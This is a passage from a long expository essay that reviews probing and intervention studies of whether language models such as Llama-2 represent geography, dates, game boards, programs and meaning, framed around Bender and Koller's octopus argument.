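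However, these figures understate what the activations contain. Fitting a probe reduces its total error, and nearly all of the variation is between countries, so the weights mostly serve to get the country right. Barenholtz avoided this problem in another test by removing from the activations everything a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then fitting a new probe to what was left. Its R² was close to zero, as one would expect of a probe that can't distinguish Norway from Egypt. But its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much higher than before.

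That is the best evidence in his paper that Llama-2 represents more than which country a place is in. He calls the language models' advantage within groups modest, which is true of the original probe but understates this result. When he removed the part of the remainder that static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equally large random part left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Static vectors therefore share some of the ordering within countries, but most of it remains without them. For dates, the correlation within centuries was only 0.13 to begin with, and it fell to 0.03.

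Gurnee and Tegmark's list of American places supports the same conclusion. A probe fitted only to places in the United States had an R² of 0.80 with Llama-2-7B, which would be impossible if the model represented nothing finer than countries. But that score could come from information about which state each place is in, just as a score on the world map could come from information about countries. On the world list, the state names in entries such as "Iowa's Dallas County" would also help a probe put American places in order. The evidence is weaker at smaller scales. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a New York borough out of the fitting, the 7B model's proximity error for places there was 0.473, hardly better than the 0.5 of random guessing.

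### Leaving out a continent

When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data, the probe still did far better than random on that country, but it could have relied on examples from neighbouring countries. Barenholtz left out whole continents, so the probe had to locate a region without nearby examples.

Every representation predicted the missing coordinates worse than guessing their average would, with R² between −0.94 and −0.22 for the word vectors and language models. The entity vectors scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. When the probe was fitted without the Americas, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 152 degrees, enough to move Chicago to the longitude of Afghanistan. When the probe was fitted on a random selection of places from every continent, the median error was 8 degrees.

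The Americas are an especially hard case because they lie further west than almost every place used to fit the probe. If a model stores longitude as a set of waves, as Karkada and colleagues found for word embeddings, a probe has to add the waves up into a straight line. Weights that do this from Portugal to Japan may not continue the line across the Atlantic, even if the model's own arrangement is orderly. The probe's failure on the Americas is therefore only weak evidence that Llama-2 has no map.

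Asia is a fairer test, since the fitting set has places to its west in Europe and Africa and to its east in Oceania. Llama-2's median error for Asian latitudes was only 6.5 degrees, about twice what it was with a random selection. Its median error for longitude was about 70 degrees, roughly the distance from Istanbul to Hanoi. A model with a single east–west direction running through Europe, Asia and Australia should have done much better.

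For dates, Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one period at a time. Leaving out everyone who died from 1815 onwards is a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark's missing centuries, because the probe has examples on only one side of the gap. Llama-2's median error for these people was 337 years, compared with 101 when he chose test figures at random from the whole list. Over all five periods, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors. The language models' scores are poor, but they suggest that these models, unlike the static vectors, arrange periods in a way that extends slightly beyond the examples.

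### How fair is the comparison?

The entity vectors have an advantage over language models because the entity is already identified, while Llama-2 has to infer it from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, from which Gurnee and Tegmark took many of their names. They exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, which tend to be the easier ones for every model. Barenholtz accepts that the comparison isn't equal and calls the vectors "an existence proof". They show that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once the entity has been identified.

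The averaged word vectors, by contrast, give a low estimate of what word statistics can provide. They ignore word order, so "Dallas County" and "County Dallas" would have the same vector, and a better way of combining words might get more out of the same associations.

The largest language model in the comparison is Llama-2-7B. The 70B version's slightly higher R² on the world list would probably not change the conclusions, but a larger model might order places within countries better or do better when a continent is missing. Barenholtz says researchers should compare the baseline with larger models. His comparisons also test only what a probe can decode. He did not change any activations to see how they affect Llama-2's output, so the comparisons can't settle Davis's bet.

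### Are word associations a rival explanation?

Barenholtz concludes that a high probe score can't distinguish "a representation of the world" from associations in the training text. This makes the two sound like alternatives, but word associations depend partly on how the world is arranged.

Barenholtz searched GloVe for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to words connected with American universities and cities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words gives a coordinate, but many words correlated with latitude or longitude, some as high as 0.45. He also removed the directions spanned by country names from GloVe. This lowered the probe's score more than removing directions spanned by similar random words, but most of the score remained, so the information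 is spread over many kinds of word.

British spelling is associated with the east largely because of where Britain had colonies. A probe that relied on it would tend to place Jamaica too far east, because Jamaica uses British spelling but is in the Caribbean. A vector based on such clues would contain real information about longitude, but it would follow things that usually go with location, such as colonial history, rather than location itself.

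To tell these apart, Barenholtz suggests testing places and dates that differ from what their names and neighbouring words suggest. French Guiana would be a good candidate, because it is part of France, uses the euro and has French as its official language, but is in South America, just north of the equator. If a probe on static embeddings placed its towns too close to Europe and a probe on a language model did not, the language model would contain something that the usual associations don't provide. He also recommends that researchers who decode anything from a language model report the score of static embeddings on the same items, which takes little work and doesn't require access to the model.

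Whether Llama-2 has a map of its own matters less for the signal claim. Static word vectors are in one way better evidence against that claim than Llama-2, because a single page of coordinates in the training text hardly affects them. If a probe can recover about half of the variation in the world's coordinates from averaged word vectors, the way people use words must contain a good deal of geographic information.

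## Do models use the places and dates that probes read?

Static word vectors can show that text contains geographic information. Unlike them, Llama-2 also writes text, but the latitude a probe decodes for Cairo might not affect what it writes. Similarly, a chemist might work out a dictionary's age from its paper, even though the paper doesn't affect the definitions. If the latitude has no effect on the model's writing, it is a weak candidate for any part of what "Cairo" means in the model.

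Heinzerling and Inui (2024) point out in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* that if different inputs always produce different activations, a researcher can extract from the activations anything that the input determines. For example, the name "Cairo" is enough to look up the city's latitude in an atlas, so some formula can also get the latitude from the activations, and a probe only shows how easy it is to extract.

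### How to test for use

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how a model settles on which language to write in, uses two standard kinds of intervention, meaning deliberate changes to the activations. Let h be the activations at one layer, μ their average over many inputs, and d a direction of length 1. In simplified form, steering pushes the activations along d by an amount α, and ablation removes whatever distinguishes them from the average along d:

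steering: h′ = h + αd
ablation: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Suppose h has only two activations, (5, 0), with an average of (0, 0), and d = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along d is h · d = 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), with a reading of 5. Ablation gives (3.2, −2.4), with a reading of 0. Neither edit changes the component of h at right angles to d.

A large enough push in any direction may break the model, so researchers also push equally far in random directions. But even an effect that random pushes don't produce may not show that the model uses a coordinate. A probe's latitude direction might be a weighted sum of country features, as Gurnee and Tegmark feared. Pushing "Tokyo" along the probe's directions towards Buenos Aires would then strengthen the feature for Argentina, and the model might answer "Argentina" without representing either city's latitude.

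An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may have the same information elsewhere, and later layers may partly undo the edit. The best layer for reading information may also not be the best one for editing it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests this possibility for a model's preferences about time.

### Neurons for space and time

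A neuron in a language model is a unit inside a layer that responds to one direction in the activations and, when active, shifts them along another. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes. The activation of one such neuron, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks.

They gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film and book, each followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They then held the neuron at a range of fixed values. In all three cases, this changed the digit the model predicted. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons in the layer.

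They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles about places, art and entertainment. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the model's loss on the next token rose the most. Loss rises when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. For one space neuron, seven of the ten tokens were codes for climate types, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The largest increase was 2.1, which means the model gave the correct code about an eighth of its earlier probability. For the other space neuron, five of the ten tokens were the word "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna.

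This evidence is selective. It covers four neurons in one model, and the ten worst cases show little about a neuron's usual effect. Gurnee and Tegmark don't give the average change in loss or the worst cases for unrelated neurons. An unrelated neuron would be unlikely to produce seven climate codes, so the space neurons probably affect what the model writes about places. But climate types and continents are categories, and a neuron could affect them without encoding a coordinate.

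The role of neuron 3610 is also less clear than the experiment with decades suggests. When Gurnee and Tegmark set it to zero, only two of the ten tokens whose predictions worsened most were digits in a date. Most of the others were parts of titles. Information about the period may help the model narrow down a title, or the neuron may do more than track dates.

### Moving cities

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to change where a model places a city. They fitted probes for coordinates to two fairly small models, including GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). They then adjusted the model's activations for a city in many small steps, each moving the probe's prediction toward or away from a chosen location.

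In one test, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved cities towards their true locations at an earlier layer, and less accurate when they moved them away. Adding random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. If coordinates determined the country, the classifier should have placed Tokyo in Argentina.

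The other test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and continued "is located in the country of". After 80 steps towards the true location, accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points. After 80 steps away from it, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra information about location didn't help because the model was already close to the best it could do. But before these changes, it named the right country for only about half of the cities. If it relied on the location that the probe decodes, correcting that location should have fixed many of the wrong answers.

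The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80 steps away from the truth could take the activations far outside their normal range. With squared error, these steps get larger as the prediction gets worse, while steps towards the truth get smaller as the prediction improves. Chen and colleagues compared the edits with random noise for the classifier but report no such comparison for GPT-Neo's own predictions.

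### Changing birth years

Heinzerling and Inui got clearer results with dates. They asked Llama-2-13B for numerical facts about 1,000 well-known people or places at a time, and looked for directions in the activations that predicted the model's answers rather than the true values. They then took 100 new names for each kind of fact, pushed the activations along one direction at a time and asked for the number again.

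The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As Heinzerling and Inui pushed further along one direction, the model gave his birth year as 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the opposite way brought it down to 1880. To measure how consistently the answers rose with the push, they used a rank correlation, where 1 means that a stronger push never gave a lower number. The average was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.55 for longitude. Longitude may have scored lower partly because it jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific.

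The directions also changed answers they weren't meant to. Pushing along a birth-year direction changed the model's answer for the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable because someone born in 1968 can't have died in 1950. But the side effects were large across most kinds of fact. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted fact and 0.53 for the others. The gap was wider in the 13B model. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of the directions track the size of numbers in general. When they pushed along the main population direction for Zittau, a German town, the answer went from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the world's population.

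These experiments show that Llama-2 uses the directions when asked for the number. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether it uses them for anything else, such as answering whether Einstein or Popper was born earlier. If the model compares birth years to answer this, moving Popper's to 1860 should change the answer from Einstein to Popper, because Einstein was born in 1879. If the direction only helps the model give a year when asked for one, the answer might stay the same.

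Tehenan and colleagues report a more recent intervention on space in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). They found three directions that represent how objects are arranged, such as one being above or to the left of another. Steering along them had the intended effect in 74.3% of cases overall, and in all 100 cases for "above". This is good evidence that a language model uses spatial relations, but these are relations between objects, not places on the Earth.

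### Othello

The clearest interventions involve a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of Othello games for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Each transcript is just a list of squares, and the model was given no information about the rules, or even about the existence of a board. It learned to predict legal moves very accurately, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them.

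In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Knowing the colour of every disc therefore helps to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues found that a probe could read these colours from the activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe was enough if its labels recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

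Both groups then edited the model's internal representation of the board. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a white disc on D4 lies between the empty square D3 and a black disc on D5. Black can play D3 and trap the white disc. If a researcher edits the activations so that D4 reads as black, D3 should stop being a legal move, unless it traps white discs in another direction. In both studies, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

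The Othello edits are stronger evidence than anyone has for Llama-2's map, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves an edit should add or remove. The probe's labels can't explain the result, since the model's later layers have to turn the edited board into the right set of moves. No comparable rules determine what a model should write about Cairo after an edit moves the city 30 degrees north.

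Even so, a model may track only as much of the board as it needs to determine the legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, further trained Othello models to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. When the researchers trained the models on other tasks, the models also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

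### Planets

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. This test resembles Guerzhoy's comparison between the octopus and an astronomer.

They trained a model on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its force predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For one set of solar systems, the best formula they found was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Each of the five sets gave a different formula, and none matched Newton's law.

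This shows that excellent predictions don't require the theory a physicist would use. Kepler, for example, predicted orbits well without Newton's law. But the test may be partly unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. The positions may therefore not reveal the mass, which is needed to calculate the force. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used a predictor that received the masses directly, and it recovered Newton's law.

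### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. Some models learned from the shortest routes and others from random walks.

Nearly all of the turns the models predicted were legal, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the activations. But legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are almost never full.

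They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal, so a model with a coherent map should treat the two routes alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. Detours also hurt the models' performance. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%.

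Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model by examining its activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from when the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors let them identify the current intersection 99.7% of the time.

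They used these vectors to "teleport" the taxi. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the model's activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then predicted the right move from the new intersection. It never predicted that move without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's vector.

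Beckmann and colleagues also found a pair of directions in the activations that represents which way the destination lies. When they removed this pair, the model still made legal moves, but it reached the most distant destinations only 23% of the time instead of 94%. Removing a random pair of directions made no difference.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's errors to losing track of the taxi's position. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, so the model can mistake one intersection for another when the signal for the correct one is weak. This happened mostly on long routes, and the routes in Vafa and colleagues' map test were typically much longer than those in the training data. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. For a similar reason, Teoh and colleagues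 had already chosen different test routes in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), to avoid mistaking failures of long-range planning for a faulty map.

In the shortest-route model, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from the activations, although the model's predicted turns were almost always legal. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that a model can predict well and still have a poor map, but they were wrong to infer from bad routes that the random-walk model's map was poor.

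### Is a coordinate ever what the model uses?

Beckmann and colleagues also decoded latitude and longitude from the vectors for the intersections, with an R² of 0.988 for each, but they say they did not show that the model uses these coordinates. Teleporting the taxi shows that the model uses information about which intersection the taxi is at, but a list of intersections and the streets that connect them could be enough for that. The compass is evidence that the model uses a direction in space, which is closer to a coordinate but isn't one. Even an untrained copy of the network gave an R² of about 0.5, so a moderate score doesn't require the model to have learned anything.

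The evidence for language models is weaker, especially for places. Edits along date directions change the dates that Llama-2 gives in a fairly orderly way. Edits related to location change climate types, continents and, to some extent, countries, but features for regions could explain all of these changes. The exception is Heinzerling and Inui's edits, which changed the coordinates that the model gave when asked, though longitude responded less consistently than birth year.

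A better test would shift Tromsø's position in the model 400 kilometres down the coast, still within Norway, and then ask several different questions about the city. The answers should now place it south of Narvik and closer to Oslo, with a sunrise on New Year's Day, which the real Tromsø doesn't have. If the answers all changed by about the right amount, the best explanation would be that the model uses something like a latitude. None of these studies ran this test or settled Davis's bet that a language model's errors about distance won't match the errors in its decoded map.

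The signal claim doesn't depend on whether models use these places and dates, because text could contain geographic information that no model uses. The answer matters more for the parrot definition, which describes how a language model produces text. If a city's location helps determine which words the model produces, defenders of the definition can no longer argue that it has no model of the world.

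## Can structure learned from text be matched to the world without labelled pairs?

Suppose someone has read that Alder is 3 kilometres from Birch, Birch is 4 kilometres from Cedar, and Cedar is 5 kilometres from Alder. They then find a map that shows the three towns as unnamed dots. There are six ways to assign the names to the dots, but only one matches the distances. The reader can therefore label the map correctly without being told which town any dot represents.

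If every town were 4 kilometres from the other two, all six labellings would fit, and reading more about distances wouldn't help. The reader would need two anchors, meaning dots that somebody else has labelled. If only two of the three distances were equal, two labellings would fit and one well-chosen anchor would be enough.

Bender and Koller's signal claim is that a learner can't work out from expressions alone what they go with. The triangle shows that a learner can sometimes do this using the relations between expressions, if those relations are irregular enough and the learner finds the same ones among the things. But the reader also had to know that the three names belonged, as a group, to those three dots. A map with 100 dots has 161,700 possible sets of three, and some of those would probably form nearly the same triangle.

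The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics is closer to the equidistant towns. Twelve evenly spaced months fit the calendar in 24 ways, because January can go in any of twelve places and the circle can run in either direction. Labelling January and February would leave only one fit, but labelling January and July would leave two, because July is opposite January in both directions. Real word statistics are less regular than this, but an irregularity helps with the matching only if the world has it too. For example, the verb "may" distorts the circle, but the weather in May has no corresponding distortion.

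### Learning which expressions are equal

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might give a learner some access to what programs mean. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far this could go. They imagine a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as often as it likes. An oracle answers truthfully:

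ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here κ is the context (the text before and after the expression), and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in that context. The learner has no direct access to these values. After a finite number of oracle queries, it must turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't query the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

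They proved that emulation is possible for all "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in ordinary arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals the expression. It uses the position of the first match as the representation. The search stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "3+5", so they get the same representation.

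If the oracle's answers count as form, this contradicts the signal claim as applied to whether two expressions in these languages mean the same thing. But the learner has connected "8" only to a position in a list, so it could know that 3+5 equals 8 and still be unable to tell eight coconuts from seven.

Merrill and colleagues also found a class of languages for which emulation is impossible. Each language has its own secret number, which may be infinite, and its programs check whether a given number is smaller than the secret one. If a learner tests every number up to a million and all of them are smaller, the secret number could be infinite or a finite number such as 1,000,001. Testing more numbers would still leave both possibilities open, so no learner can emulate every language in the class.

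Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't provide enough signal to emulate meaning fully. However, this obstacle has little to do with text, because a learner that could run the programs would see the result for only one number at a time and would have the same doubt. They also point out that the problem disappears if the numbers have a known maximum. The learner can then keep halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million.

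A more serious limitation is that no collection of text is as helpful as the oracle. A language model can't choose its questions. It gets only the statements people happened to make, mostly because they believed them, and must infer what is false from what they left out. Writers also disagree. If the oracle called two expressions equal whenever at least one writer thought so, even unlimited questions might not settle whether they had the same meaning. English also has words like "that", whose meaning can depend on things outside the text. Merrill and colleagues expect such complications to make learning harder, but don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages.

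### Equations without an oracle

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether a real language model could learn from assertions alone. They trained a model built like a small GPT-2 on equations between logical formulas, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where T means true, F false, ∧ "and", and ∨ "or". Both sides of each equation had the same truth value, but neither side was ever a bare T or F.

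A probe on the model's activations was 98.8% accurate at telling whether two new formulas had the same truth value, compared with about 50% for a probe on an untrained copy. Wu and colleagues also tested the model without a probe, by having it complete equations with one symbol missing from the right-hand side. It gave the correct symbol the higher probability 97% of the time on average. They present this as a reply to Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals".

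For every equation a = b in the training data, Wu and colleagues added a = a, b = b and b = a. When they left out equations with the same formula on both sides, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. People seldom write "Cairo is Cairo", so meaning may be harder to learn from ordinary text, though such text also contains many clues that these equations lacked.

Wu and colleagues then changed the logical language so that a negated T or F could reverse the meaning of the same symbol elsewhere in the formula. The language was no longer transparent, and accuracy with the same simple probe fell to about 80%.

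English isn't transparent either. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. But "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" may be true when "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, because she may not know that he was. Probes on the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT did no better than chance at telling these two kinds of clause apart once each sentence contained both. This is weak evidence about what models can learn from text, because both models are small and old by current standards.

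The logical language also has a symmetry like that of the equidistant towns. Swapping T with F and ∧ with ∨ throughout keeps every correct equation correct. For example, (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where both sides are false, becomes (F ∨ T) = (T ∧ T), where both sides are true. So a learner that has only equations can't determine whether T means true or false, however many equations it gets and however accurately it completes them. One anchor, such as the fact that T means true, would be enough for it to work out the meanings of F, ∧ and ∨.

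### Entailment from what people leave out

People tend not to follow a sentence with one that contradicts it or adds nothing. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat" or "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that such habits can reveal entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another.

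They start with writers who pick sentences at random from those they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose, for example, that a third of writers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one and a third believe he has two. The only sentences are "Cats exist", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats", and everyone writes two sentences, with repeats allowed. Only the writers who believe he has two cats write "at least two", and they choose each of the three sentences a third of the time. So "at least two" followed by "at least one" makes up 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 of all texts. "At least two" written twice also makes up 1/27, so we can infer that "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

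In the other direction, the frequencies differ. "At least one" followed by "at least two" again makes up 1/27 of texts. "At least one" written twice makes up 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9) = 13/108, over three times as many, because writers who believe there is only one cat can produce it too. A learner could therefore work out which sentence entails which by counting, without knowing anything about cats.

Real people also try to be informative and brief. For idealized writers who balance these two aims, Merrill and colleagues proved a more complicated test:

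x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of a text. The right-hand side measures how willing writers are to repeat y right after writing it, which is redundant. If they are equally unwilling to add y after x, then x must imply y.

Merrill and colleagues estimate that doing the test by counting would take about ten billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on. For ten-word sentences, it would take about ten million times as many. In practice, a language model would have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen.

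In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. It detected entailment better than chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, and generally did better with models that were better at predicting text. But it mostly worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. An entailed sentence should be unusually unlikely because it is redundant, but the models tended to give it a higher probability than other sentences. The test did work in the predicted direction for sentences whose entailment depended on "and" or "or".

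The likely reason is that people repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. In six collections of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the theory allows about one in 100,000.

These results are evidence that text carries information about entailment and that language models pick some of it up. But the researchers learned which way to read the score from pairs that people had labelled. A learner that trusted the theory would usually have got entailment backwards. A single labelled pair could correct this for most sentences, but could mislead the learner about those with "and" or "or". Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a learner could judge every entailment correctly and still not know which animals are cats.

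### Programs and a robot

In Bender and Koller's Java case, a model trained only on code has to produce a program's output. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) reports a related experiment with Karel, a simple teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. The experiment used five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker.

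Jin and Rinard trained a model from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the training text showed five grids as they were before and after the program ran. Because the data included these 2.5 million input–output pairs, the experiment tests the case that Bender and Koller conceded, where the data include unit tests, and not their original case. Jin and Rinard trained the model only to predict the next token and gave it no other help in interpreting the pairs. When they gave it new pairs of grids, 92.4% of the programs it wrote produced the right results.

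The training text never included the state of the grid between commands. Jin and Rinard fitted probes to test whether the model kept track of it anyway. They used the probes to read which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting position and whether there was an obstacle ahead as the model wrote a program. Over the second half of the model's training, the probes became more accurate as the model got better at writing correct programs.

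A probe might do this by itself if the activations merely listed the commands so far, since it could learn what each command does from its labels. Jin and Rinard therefore invented new meanings for the commands, worked out where the robot would have been under those meanings, and fitted new probes to the same activations. If the activations only listed commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to read as the real ones. In one version they swapped left and right, and in the other they scrambled all the meanings, so that "turn right", for instance, moved the robot forward. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

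| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The real meanings were always easier to read, which supports the view that the model represents some of what its programs do. The drop is small when left and right are swapped, as expected, because a probe can get the new path by reflecting the old one. The two-layer network's high score on the scrambled meanings is more concerning. It suggests that flexible probes compute much of the answer themselves, and that the 82.3% therefore overstates how directly the activations encode the robot's position.

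Bender and Koller were therefore wrong, at least for a language this simple, to think that a learner would need special equipment to benefit from tests. But the grids are also text, and they are symmetrical too. If you read every row from right to left and swap the symbols for east and west, the same training text describes a mirror-image world in which "turn left" means turning right, so a model could not learn from any amount of this text which way a real robot should turn.

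### Photographs

Bender and Koller's other case was a model trained on text and photographs with nothing to connect the two. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to connect them using relations, as in the example of the three towns, in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. A text model may place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "aeroplane", and an image model may do the same with photographs of cats, dogs and aeroplanes.

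They took ten types of thing, each with photographs and a name. For each type they averaged the image model's vectors for its photographs, and separately averaged a text model's vectors for phrases containing its name. They measured the distance between every two image averages (X) and every two text averages (Y), then looked for the matching π that made this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Yπ(i)π(j))²

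The same formula works for the three towns. Suppose the reader thinks the distances are 3.5, 3.8 and 5.2 instead of 3, 4 and 5. If we count each pair once, the correct labelling has a sum of 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.33. Swapping Alder and Cedar gives 0.25 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.93, so the correct labelling still fits better. But if the reader's first two distances were the other way round, 3.8 and 3.5, the wrong labelling would fit better by the same margin. Matching can therefore still work when the distances are somewhat wrong, but not when the errors change which things are closer together.

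Ten types can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, and a random matching gets 10% of the types right on average. Most combinations of models did better. The best results came from DINOv2, a model trained on images without text or labels, which reached 80% on one set of photographs and 100% on another. Some of the other image models were trained with captions or labels, so DINOv2 is the fairest test of whether images and text can be matched without labelled pairs.

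The matching procedure used no labels linking individual photographs to words, but people had already sorted the photographs into ten groups, and the ten words were the correct names for those groups. Schnaus and colleagues removed part of this help by having a program group the photographs by similarity. The best combination of models then matched 51.1% of the photographs to the right word, which is far above chance. The procedure was still given the ten words, which a learner would have to discover.

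Larger sets were harder. Schnaus and colleagues got high accuracy with some sets of up to about 40 types, but they had used the true pairing to choose types whose distances agreed best. This shows that such sets exist, but not that a learner without labels could find them. Finding the best match is also difficult. In one comparison with only ten types, the best match was entirely correct, but three quicker search methods almost always missed it, and their accuracy was between 19% and 38%. This difficulty matters for engineers, but it matters little for the octopus thought experiment, which sets no limit on the octopus's intelligence.

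Schnaus and colleagues build on the "platonic representation hypothesis". Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that text models and image models represent the relations between things more similarly as the models and their training data grow. The matching experiments give this hypothesis only partial support. The match depended more on how an image model was trained than on its size, and adding some types of thing always spoiled it. Schnaus and colleagues think blind matching is highly unlikely to work for concepts such as "freedom of speech", which appear in text but not in photographs.

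Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. Schnaus and colleagues measured how well the distances between images agreed with the distances between their captions, then shuffled more and more of the captions. The agreement fell steadily, as expected if the distances reflect what the images show. But it also fell, from a much lower starting point, when they used an untrained network or just the colours of the pixels. Photographs of different animals often have green backgrounds, for example, so they resemble each other before any model has learned what an animal is. This similarity is still useful for the signal claim, since a learner could use it to connect words with pictures. But because of it, a weak match isn't evidence that two models share a concept.

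The experiment's task is also much easier than answering Bender and Koller's questions about the jumping dogs and Kim's remark. Besides matching the word "dog" to a set of dog photographs, a learner would have to match "jumping", count the right animals and work out what Kim had in mind.

### Colours and maps

Michael's octopus needed three accurate colour scales to learn "lavender", and six anchors, one for each end of each scale. There is some evidence that real models come close to having accurate scales. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared language models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours is meant to reflect how different they look to people. They found that the two arrangements were geometrically aligned, but thought a perfect correspondence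 was unlikely because much besides perception affects how people use colour words.

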